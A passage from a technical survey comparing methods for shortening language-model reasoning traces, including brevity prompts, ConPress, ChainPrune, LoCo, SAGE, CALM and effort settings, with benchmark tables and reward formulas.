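Selection and length penalties can only encourage short responses that a model already writes by chance. Chen and colleagues trimmed responses to lengths the model seldom reaches by itself. Other methods shorten reasoning by changing the prompt, by recombining or regenerating parts of a trace, or by intervening while the model writes. Many of these methods still need varied samples, but the samples don't always have to differ in total length.

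### Asking for brevity

The simplest method is to tell the model to be brief. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) told seven models to reason "as concisely as possible" on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming problems. The table shows the change in reasoning tokens, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −9.8% / +0.6 | −20.9% / −5.6 |
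| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −15.9% / +2.4 | −0.2% / −1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −11.9% / +1.8 | −6.1% / −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −16.8% / +1.8 | −19.0% / +1.6 |
| QwQ-32B | −5.4% / 0.0 | −7.8% / +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −30.9% / +3.1 | −30.5% / +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −50.5% / +4.9 | −48.7% / −2.6 |

GPT-OSS-20B cut its reasoning in half, possibly because it has built-in effort settings and so already responds to requests about length. The distilled models saved so little that avoiding a few endless loops could explain some of their savings. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 9.8% saving on HumanEval is 375 tokens per response. With 164 problems and a limit of 16,384 tokens, about four fewer responses looping to the limit would produce the whole saving.

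The paper also compares this instruction with selection, here fine-tuning on the shortest correct response out of three. On four other software tasks, both methods shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning by an average of 17.3%, but the fine-tuned model was far more accurate. On mathematical problems that the model solves by writing a program, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 55.6% with the instruction and rose to 73.6% after fine-tuning.

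But selecting the shortest responses doesn't seem to explain the saving from fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues saved 17.8% by fine-tuning the model on its own responses without that selection. Their full method saves 34.6% because it also discards responses well above the median length of the whole training set, so it relies partly on differences between questions.

### Several questions in one prompt

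Adding a second question shortens reasoning more than asking for brevity does. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking a problem from MATH, added various things to the prompt, and measured the length of the reasoning trace for the original problem.

| Addition to the prompt | Saving, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Saving, Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
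| An unrelated statement | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| An empty space for a second question | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| An instruction to be concise | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| "1+1=?" | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| A hard second question | 49.3% | 45.9% |

The difficulty of the second question hardly matters. With eight questions in the prompt, the reductions reach 67.3% and 63.0%. The whole distribution of lengths shifts down, so the effect doesn't come from removing a few very long traces. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting several questions in a prompt makes more concise continuations more likely, but the experiment doesn't show why.

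Putting two questions in one prompt lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 91.6% to 66.2%, so ConPress uses multi-question prompts only to create training data. The model answers three questions in one prompt, and software separates the traces and discards those with wrong answers. The model then trains on each remaining trace as a response to its question alone.

ConPress still uses some selection. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 24,000 packed responses yielded 51,000 usable traces, of which 84.9% were correct. That is an average of about five correct traces for each of the 8,000 questions, and the researchers kept the shortest one for each question.

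They also compared ConPress with two methods that depend on the ordinary spread in response lengths, using the same models and benchmarks. The table gives the average change in tokens over five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Fine-tuning on the shortest response | DPO, shortest against longest | ConPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.9% / +0.2 | −13.1% / −0.9 | −48.7% / −0.6 |
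| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.5% / +0.6 | −31.4% / −2.3 | −33.9% / 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.1% / −0.1 | −32.2% / +0.8 | −40.2% / −0.2 |

Preference training on the shortest and longest responses worked much less well for Qwen3 than for the distilled models, while ConPress worked best for Qwen3. Both results could be explained by Qwen3's responses to the same question varying less in length. Zhai and colleagues found less variation in a larger Qwen3 model, although they measured the redundant share of a trace rather than its length.

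The fine-tuning results are a weaker comparison because the training settings may have been unsuitable. Pan and colleagues used similar fine-tuning to shorten the same 7B model's MATH-500 responses by 41%, but fine-tuning did not shorten responses here.

ConPress also shortens the reasoning before the first correct answer, which cutting a response after that answer cannot do. On MATH-500, this part of the 7B model's reasoning fell by 38%, from 1,681 to 1,038 tokens, and the reasoning after the first correct answer fell by 72%, from 1,320 to 365. On science and engineering questions from MMLU, which were not in the training data, the model used 33% fewer tokens and lost 1.1 points of accuracy.

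### Joining parts of different responses

Parts of two equally long responses can be combined into a shorter one. Suppose two 1,200-token responses reach the same intermediate result, one after 300 tokens and the other after 800. Joining the first 300 tokens of one to the last 400 of the other gives a 700-token response, whereas selecting one of the two original responses would save nothing.

ChainPrune, the method of Pan and colleagues, combines steps from different responses because they found that sampling hundreds of whole responses brought only marginal gains. It samples 16 responses and converts each step into a vector that represents its meaning. If two steps from different responses have similar vectors, it merges them into one point, so a path can start in one response and continue in another. It rejects the merge if swapping the steps makes the model less certain about the tokens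 in the chain. It then searches for a correct path that is short in both tokens and steps, and uses that path as the preferred example in preference training.

A simple model shows why joining makes better use of a limited number of samples. Suppose each response has *m* parts of equal average length that vary independently, and the whole response has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each part then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the lengths follow bell curves, taking the shortest version of every part from *N* responses saves

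$$m \times c_N\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{m}\;c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N\,\sigma$ is the saving from choosing the shortest whole response. With 16 responses and one joining point, so that *m* = 2, the saving is 2.5 standard deviations. Ordinary selection would need about 100 samples to match that. Real gains should be smaller because the 16 responses won't all pass through the same intermediate result.

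ChainPrune shortened correct responses by an average of 28.1% across five benchmarks, but merging accounts for only part of the reduction. Pan and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the same loss on pairs built around the shortest whole response.

| Training pairs | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.4% | 3,709 | 54.8% | 7,346 |
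| Shortest whole response | 92.8% | 2,373 | 55.8% | 6,077 |
| ChainPrune | 93.0% | 2,170 | 58.3% | 5,688 |

Selection without merging produced 87% of ChainPrune's saving on MATH-500 and 77% on AIME 2024. ChainPrune still needs varied samples, but they can differ in their parts instead of their total length.

### Regenerating only the ending

A model may be able to finish quickly from a point where it usually keeps checking. *Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called LoCo. LoCo starts with a correct trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and looks for steps where the model's confidence in its own tokens is low and has just changed sharply. A larger model then reads the trace up to that point and judges whether the next step is redundant.

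If so, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes eight new endings from there. If the shortest correct ending is at least 300 tokens shorter than the original, it becomes the preferred example and the original becomes the rejected one. Both examples continue the same text, so DPO compares only the endings.

One example asks what day of the week July 14, 2030 is if July 3 is a Wednesday. After 28 steps, the model had found the answer, Sunday, and confirmed it in several ways. The original ending repeated the calculation by other methods and was 986 tokens long, while the new ending was 212.

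Short endings can be much easier to find than short responses. Suppose a model finds a short solution on 10% of runs and, independently, stops soon after solving the problem on 10% of runs. Only 1% of its responses do both, so a sample of eight responses has an 8% chance of containing one. If a method starts from a finished solution and samples eight new endings, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one that stops quickly.

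To compare the two approaches, Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on the shortest and longest correct responses among eight. They also tried choosing the restart points at random and having GPT-5.4 write the new endings. The table shows the change in tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training pairs | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest whole responses | −5.2% / +0.6 | −11.1% / +3.3 | −15.8% / +2.5 |
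| New endings from random points | −41.5% / −1.9 | −41.6% / −2.5 | −39.5% / +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4's endings from detected points | −35.0% / +0.3 | −31.8% / +2.1 | −36.0% / +1.7 |
| LoCo | −41.7% / +1.3 | −45.4% / +3.3 | −45.2% / +2.5 |

Restarting at random points saved nearly as many tokens as restarting at detected ones, so most of the shortening comes from regenerating the endings. Detection seems to protect 2 to 6 points of accuracy, but each test has only 30 or 40 questions.

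The advantage over training on whole responses is probably smaller than it looks. In the ConPress experiments, preference training on the shortest and longest responses cut the same model's tokens on AMC 2023 by 35%, compared with 5.2% here. The ConPress version also had a fine-tuning term, which may explain part of the difference.

LoCo trained only on mathematics, but it also shortened responses on three programming benchmarks by 23% to 36% without lowering accuracy.

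### Searching for a confident path

A search can look for short traces while the model is writing. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, propose a method called SAGE that compares partial traces by their average log-probability per token:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here *k* is the number of tokens so far and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token. SAGE holds *m* partial traces, samples 2*m* next steps for each and keeps the *m* continuations with the highest scores. The search ends once enough candidate traces have ended.

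On 100 MATH-500 problems, a version that searches token by token raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. When the search used only the probability of the latest token, responses were shorter still, but accuracy fell to 79%. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time and that ordinary sampling hides it.

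The experiment shows that the score helps to find good short traces, but the conclusion is broader than this result. The search ends when the first candidate finishes, so it favors short traces by design, much like running several responses in parallel and keeping the first to finish. The search also depends on variation, because it needs different next steps to choose from.

SAGE can also supply responses for reinforcement learning. In each group of eight responses, two come from the search and six from ordinary sampling, and the reward stays the same. The search in effect adds short responses that the model would rarely produce by chance. The table shows accuracy and average number of tokens.

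| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2% / 4,882 | 83.6% / 3,907 | 84.8% / 2,915 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6% / 3,871 | 92.0% / 3,219 | 93.0% / 2,141 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4% / 5,640 | 93.6% / 4,470 | 95.0% / 3,015 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9% / 11,669 | 24.1% / 8,263 | 26.5% / 7,479 |
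| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1% / 12,540 | 38.4% / 10,123 | 38.0% / 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3% / 18,342 | 66.6% / 13,981 | 66.6% / 10,052 |

Compared with GRPO alone, SAGE shortened responses by a further 25% to 33% on MATH-500 and 9% to 35% on AIME 2025. Training the 1.5B model took 30.2 hours, up from 27.1 with GRPO alone. The reward has no length term, so a group of eight correct responses still provides no training signal.

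The paper also includes a model trained with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which depends on the ordinary spread in response lengths. It started from the same 7B model and averaged 2,408 tokens on MATH-500 with 89.8% accuracy, so its responses were longer and less accurate than the SAGE version's. It was an existing public model, though, so differences in training data and settings may have contributed.

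### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Stopping rules need neither training nor a sample of short responses, but they do need a reliable sign that the model can already answer. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues compared the potential of three kinds of rule. For an average budget of *B* tokens, they calculated the best possible accuracy as

$$F(B) = \max \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} r_u(a_u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} c_u(a_u) \le B$$

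where $a_u$ is the stopping choice for question or trace *u*, $r_u$ is the resulting accuracy and $c_u$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The table shows the budget each kind of rule needs to match the accuracy of full reasoning (72.3%), then the highest accuracy it can reach. Budgets are percentages of the tokens in full reasoning, averaged over six models and four benchmarks.

| What the rule chooses | Budget to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
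|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| One token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Traces for the same question reach the answer at different points, so methods that stop each trace separately also benefit from this variation, even though they never compare traces.

These are upper limits that rely on knowing the correct answers, and noisy measurements inflate the 81%. When Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, all three fell below their limits. The token counts also exclude the computation needed for the stopping signal.

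A common signal that the model has finished is agreement between trial answers, which it gives after each step on a separate branch that doesn't affect its reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in *CALM*, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition problems from OlympiadBench. When consecutive trial answers first agreed, 46.0% were correct, compared with 56.4% of answers when the model continued to the end. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the model has finished.

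### Suppressing words that restart reasoning

CALM, the method in the same paper, waits for consecutive trial answers to agree but then lets the model continue. From that point, it suppresses "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The hard version bans these words completely. The soft version adds a penalty to their scores that grows with the number of times *c* the model has used them since the agreement:

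$$-10\,(1 - \rho^{\,c}), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the first use carries no penalty, the second a penalty of 5 and the third a penalty of 7.5. At a temperature of 1, a penalty of 5 makes a word about 150 times less likely relative to words without a penalty.

Liu and colleagues compared CALM with five stopping rules on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond.

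| Method | Signal | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | None | 64.6% | 8,254 |
| Answer Convergence | Trial answers agree | 36.1% | 1,432 |
| Dynasor | Trial answers agree at fixed intervals | 57.4% | 5,565 |
| TRACE | Agreement and confidence over several steps | 59.7% | 4,344 |
| PUMA | Redundant steps and a stable answer | 63.0% | 6,288 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 64.5% | 6,653 |
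| CALM, soft | Trial answers agree | 66.5% | 6,518 |
| CALM, hard | Trial answers agree | 65.7% | 6,192 |

Answer Convergence saved 83% of the tokens, but its accuracy on GPQA was 26.8%, hardly better than guessing among four options. DEER was the only stopping rule that kept almost all of the original accuracy, and it saved 19%. CALM saved 21% in its soft version and 25% in its hard version, with slightly higher accuracy than full reasoning. Savings on the other distilled models were similar.

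CALM doesn't need varied samples because it changes the probabilities directly. However, it depends on the model restarting with particular words, and a model can also reopen a question with "But" or "However", which CALM doesn't suppress. In the OlympiadBench test, suppressing the three words removed only 19.9% of the text after agreement. The comparison covers only methods that act while the model is writing, so it doesn't show how CALM would compare with selection or a length penalty under the same conditions.

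### Effort settings

Commercial models increasingly let users choose how much reasoning they want. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, the setting is a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). Raschka presumes that GPT-5.6 works similarly. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the settings in either family.

He describes two likely methods. A developer can include the effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and apply a stronger length penalty at low effort. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with a response of suitable length. He suspects that OpenAI combined the two. The makers of several open models have disclosed more:

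| Model | Settings | Training, as disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | No reasoning, High, Max | Separate versions with different length penalties and context windows, distilled into one model |
| Kimi K3 | Low, High, Max | Nine specialists, one for each effort level in three domains, distilled into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Off, Medium, Regular | Medium effort: fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-120B's medium-effort responses, then reinforcement learning with length-adjusted rewards |
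| Qwen3 | On, Off | Fine-tuning on a mixture of responses with and without traces |
| Inkling | A number from 0 to 1 | Reinforcement learning with a cost per token that depends on the requested effort |

Inkling comes from the American company Thinking Machines. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a page of developer documentation, the software puts the chosen number into a system message and uses 0.9 by default. The company has not published its reward formula. The simplest version would be

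$$r = y - \lambda(e)\,L$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the response length and $\lambda(e)$ is the cost per token at effort *e*. With GRPO's usual scaling, $\lambda(e)$ would cancel out in groups where every response is correct, just as the weight of Arora and Zanette's penalty does, so low and high effort would produce the same advantages on easy questions.

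Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, uses a token budget instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a response within the budget scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while any response over the budget scores −1. A wrong answer within the budget therefore scores higher than a correct one over it.

For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot set each problem's budget at a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses, so the method depends directly on how much those lengths vary. The budget applied only once the model solved the problem often enough, and training alternated between phases with and without the budget. According to Raschka, the method reduced token use by 25% to 30% in a test on K2 Thinking, with little change in benchmark scores.

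An effort setting lets users choose a typical response length instead of waiting for a short sample. Training with penalties or budgets still requires responses that differ in length. Fine-tuning on another model's responses does not require this variation, and Nemotron 3 Ultra first learned its medium effort setting this way.

ThinkDial, an open recipe by He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), offers three modes based on those of GPT-OSS. Its medium mode uses half as many tokens and loses less than 10% in performance. None of these results compares an effort setting with selection on the same model and benchmark. Effort settings also don't make lengths uniform. In the pricing study, GPT-5.2 always ran at high effort, but the length of its reasoning on the same AIME question varied by an average of 24% between runs.
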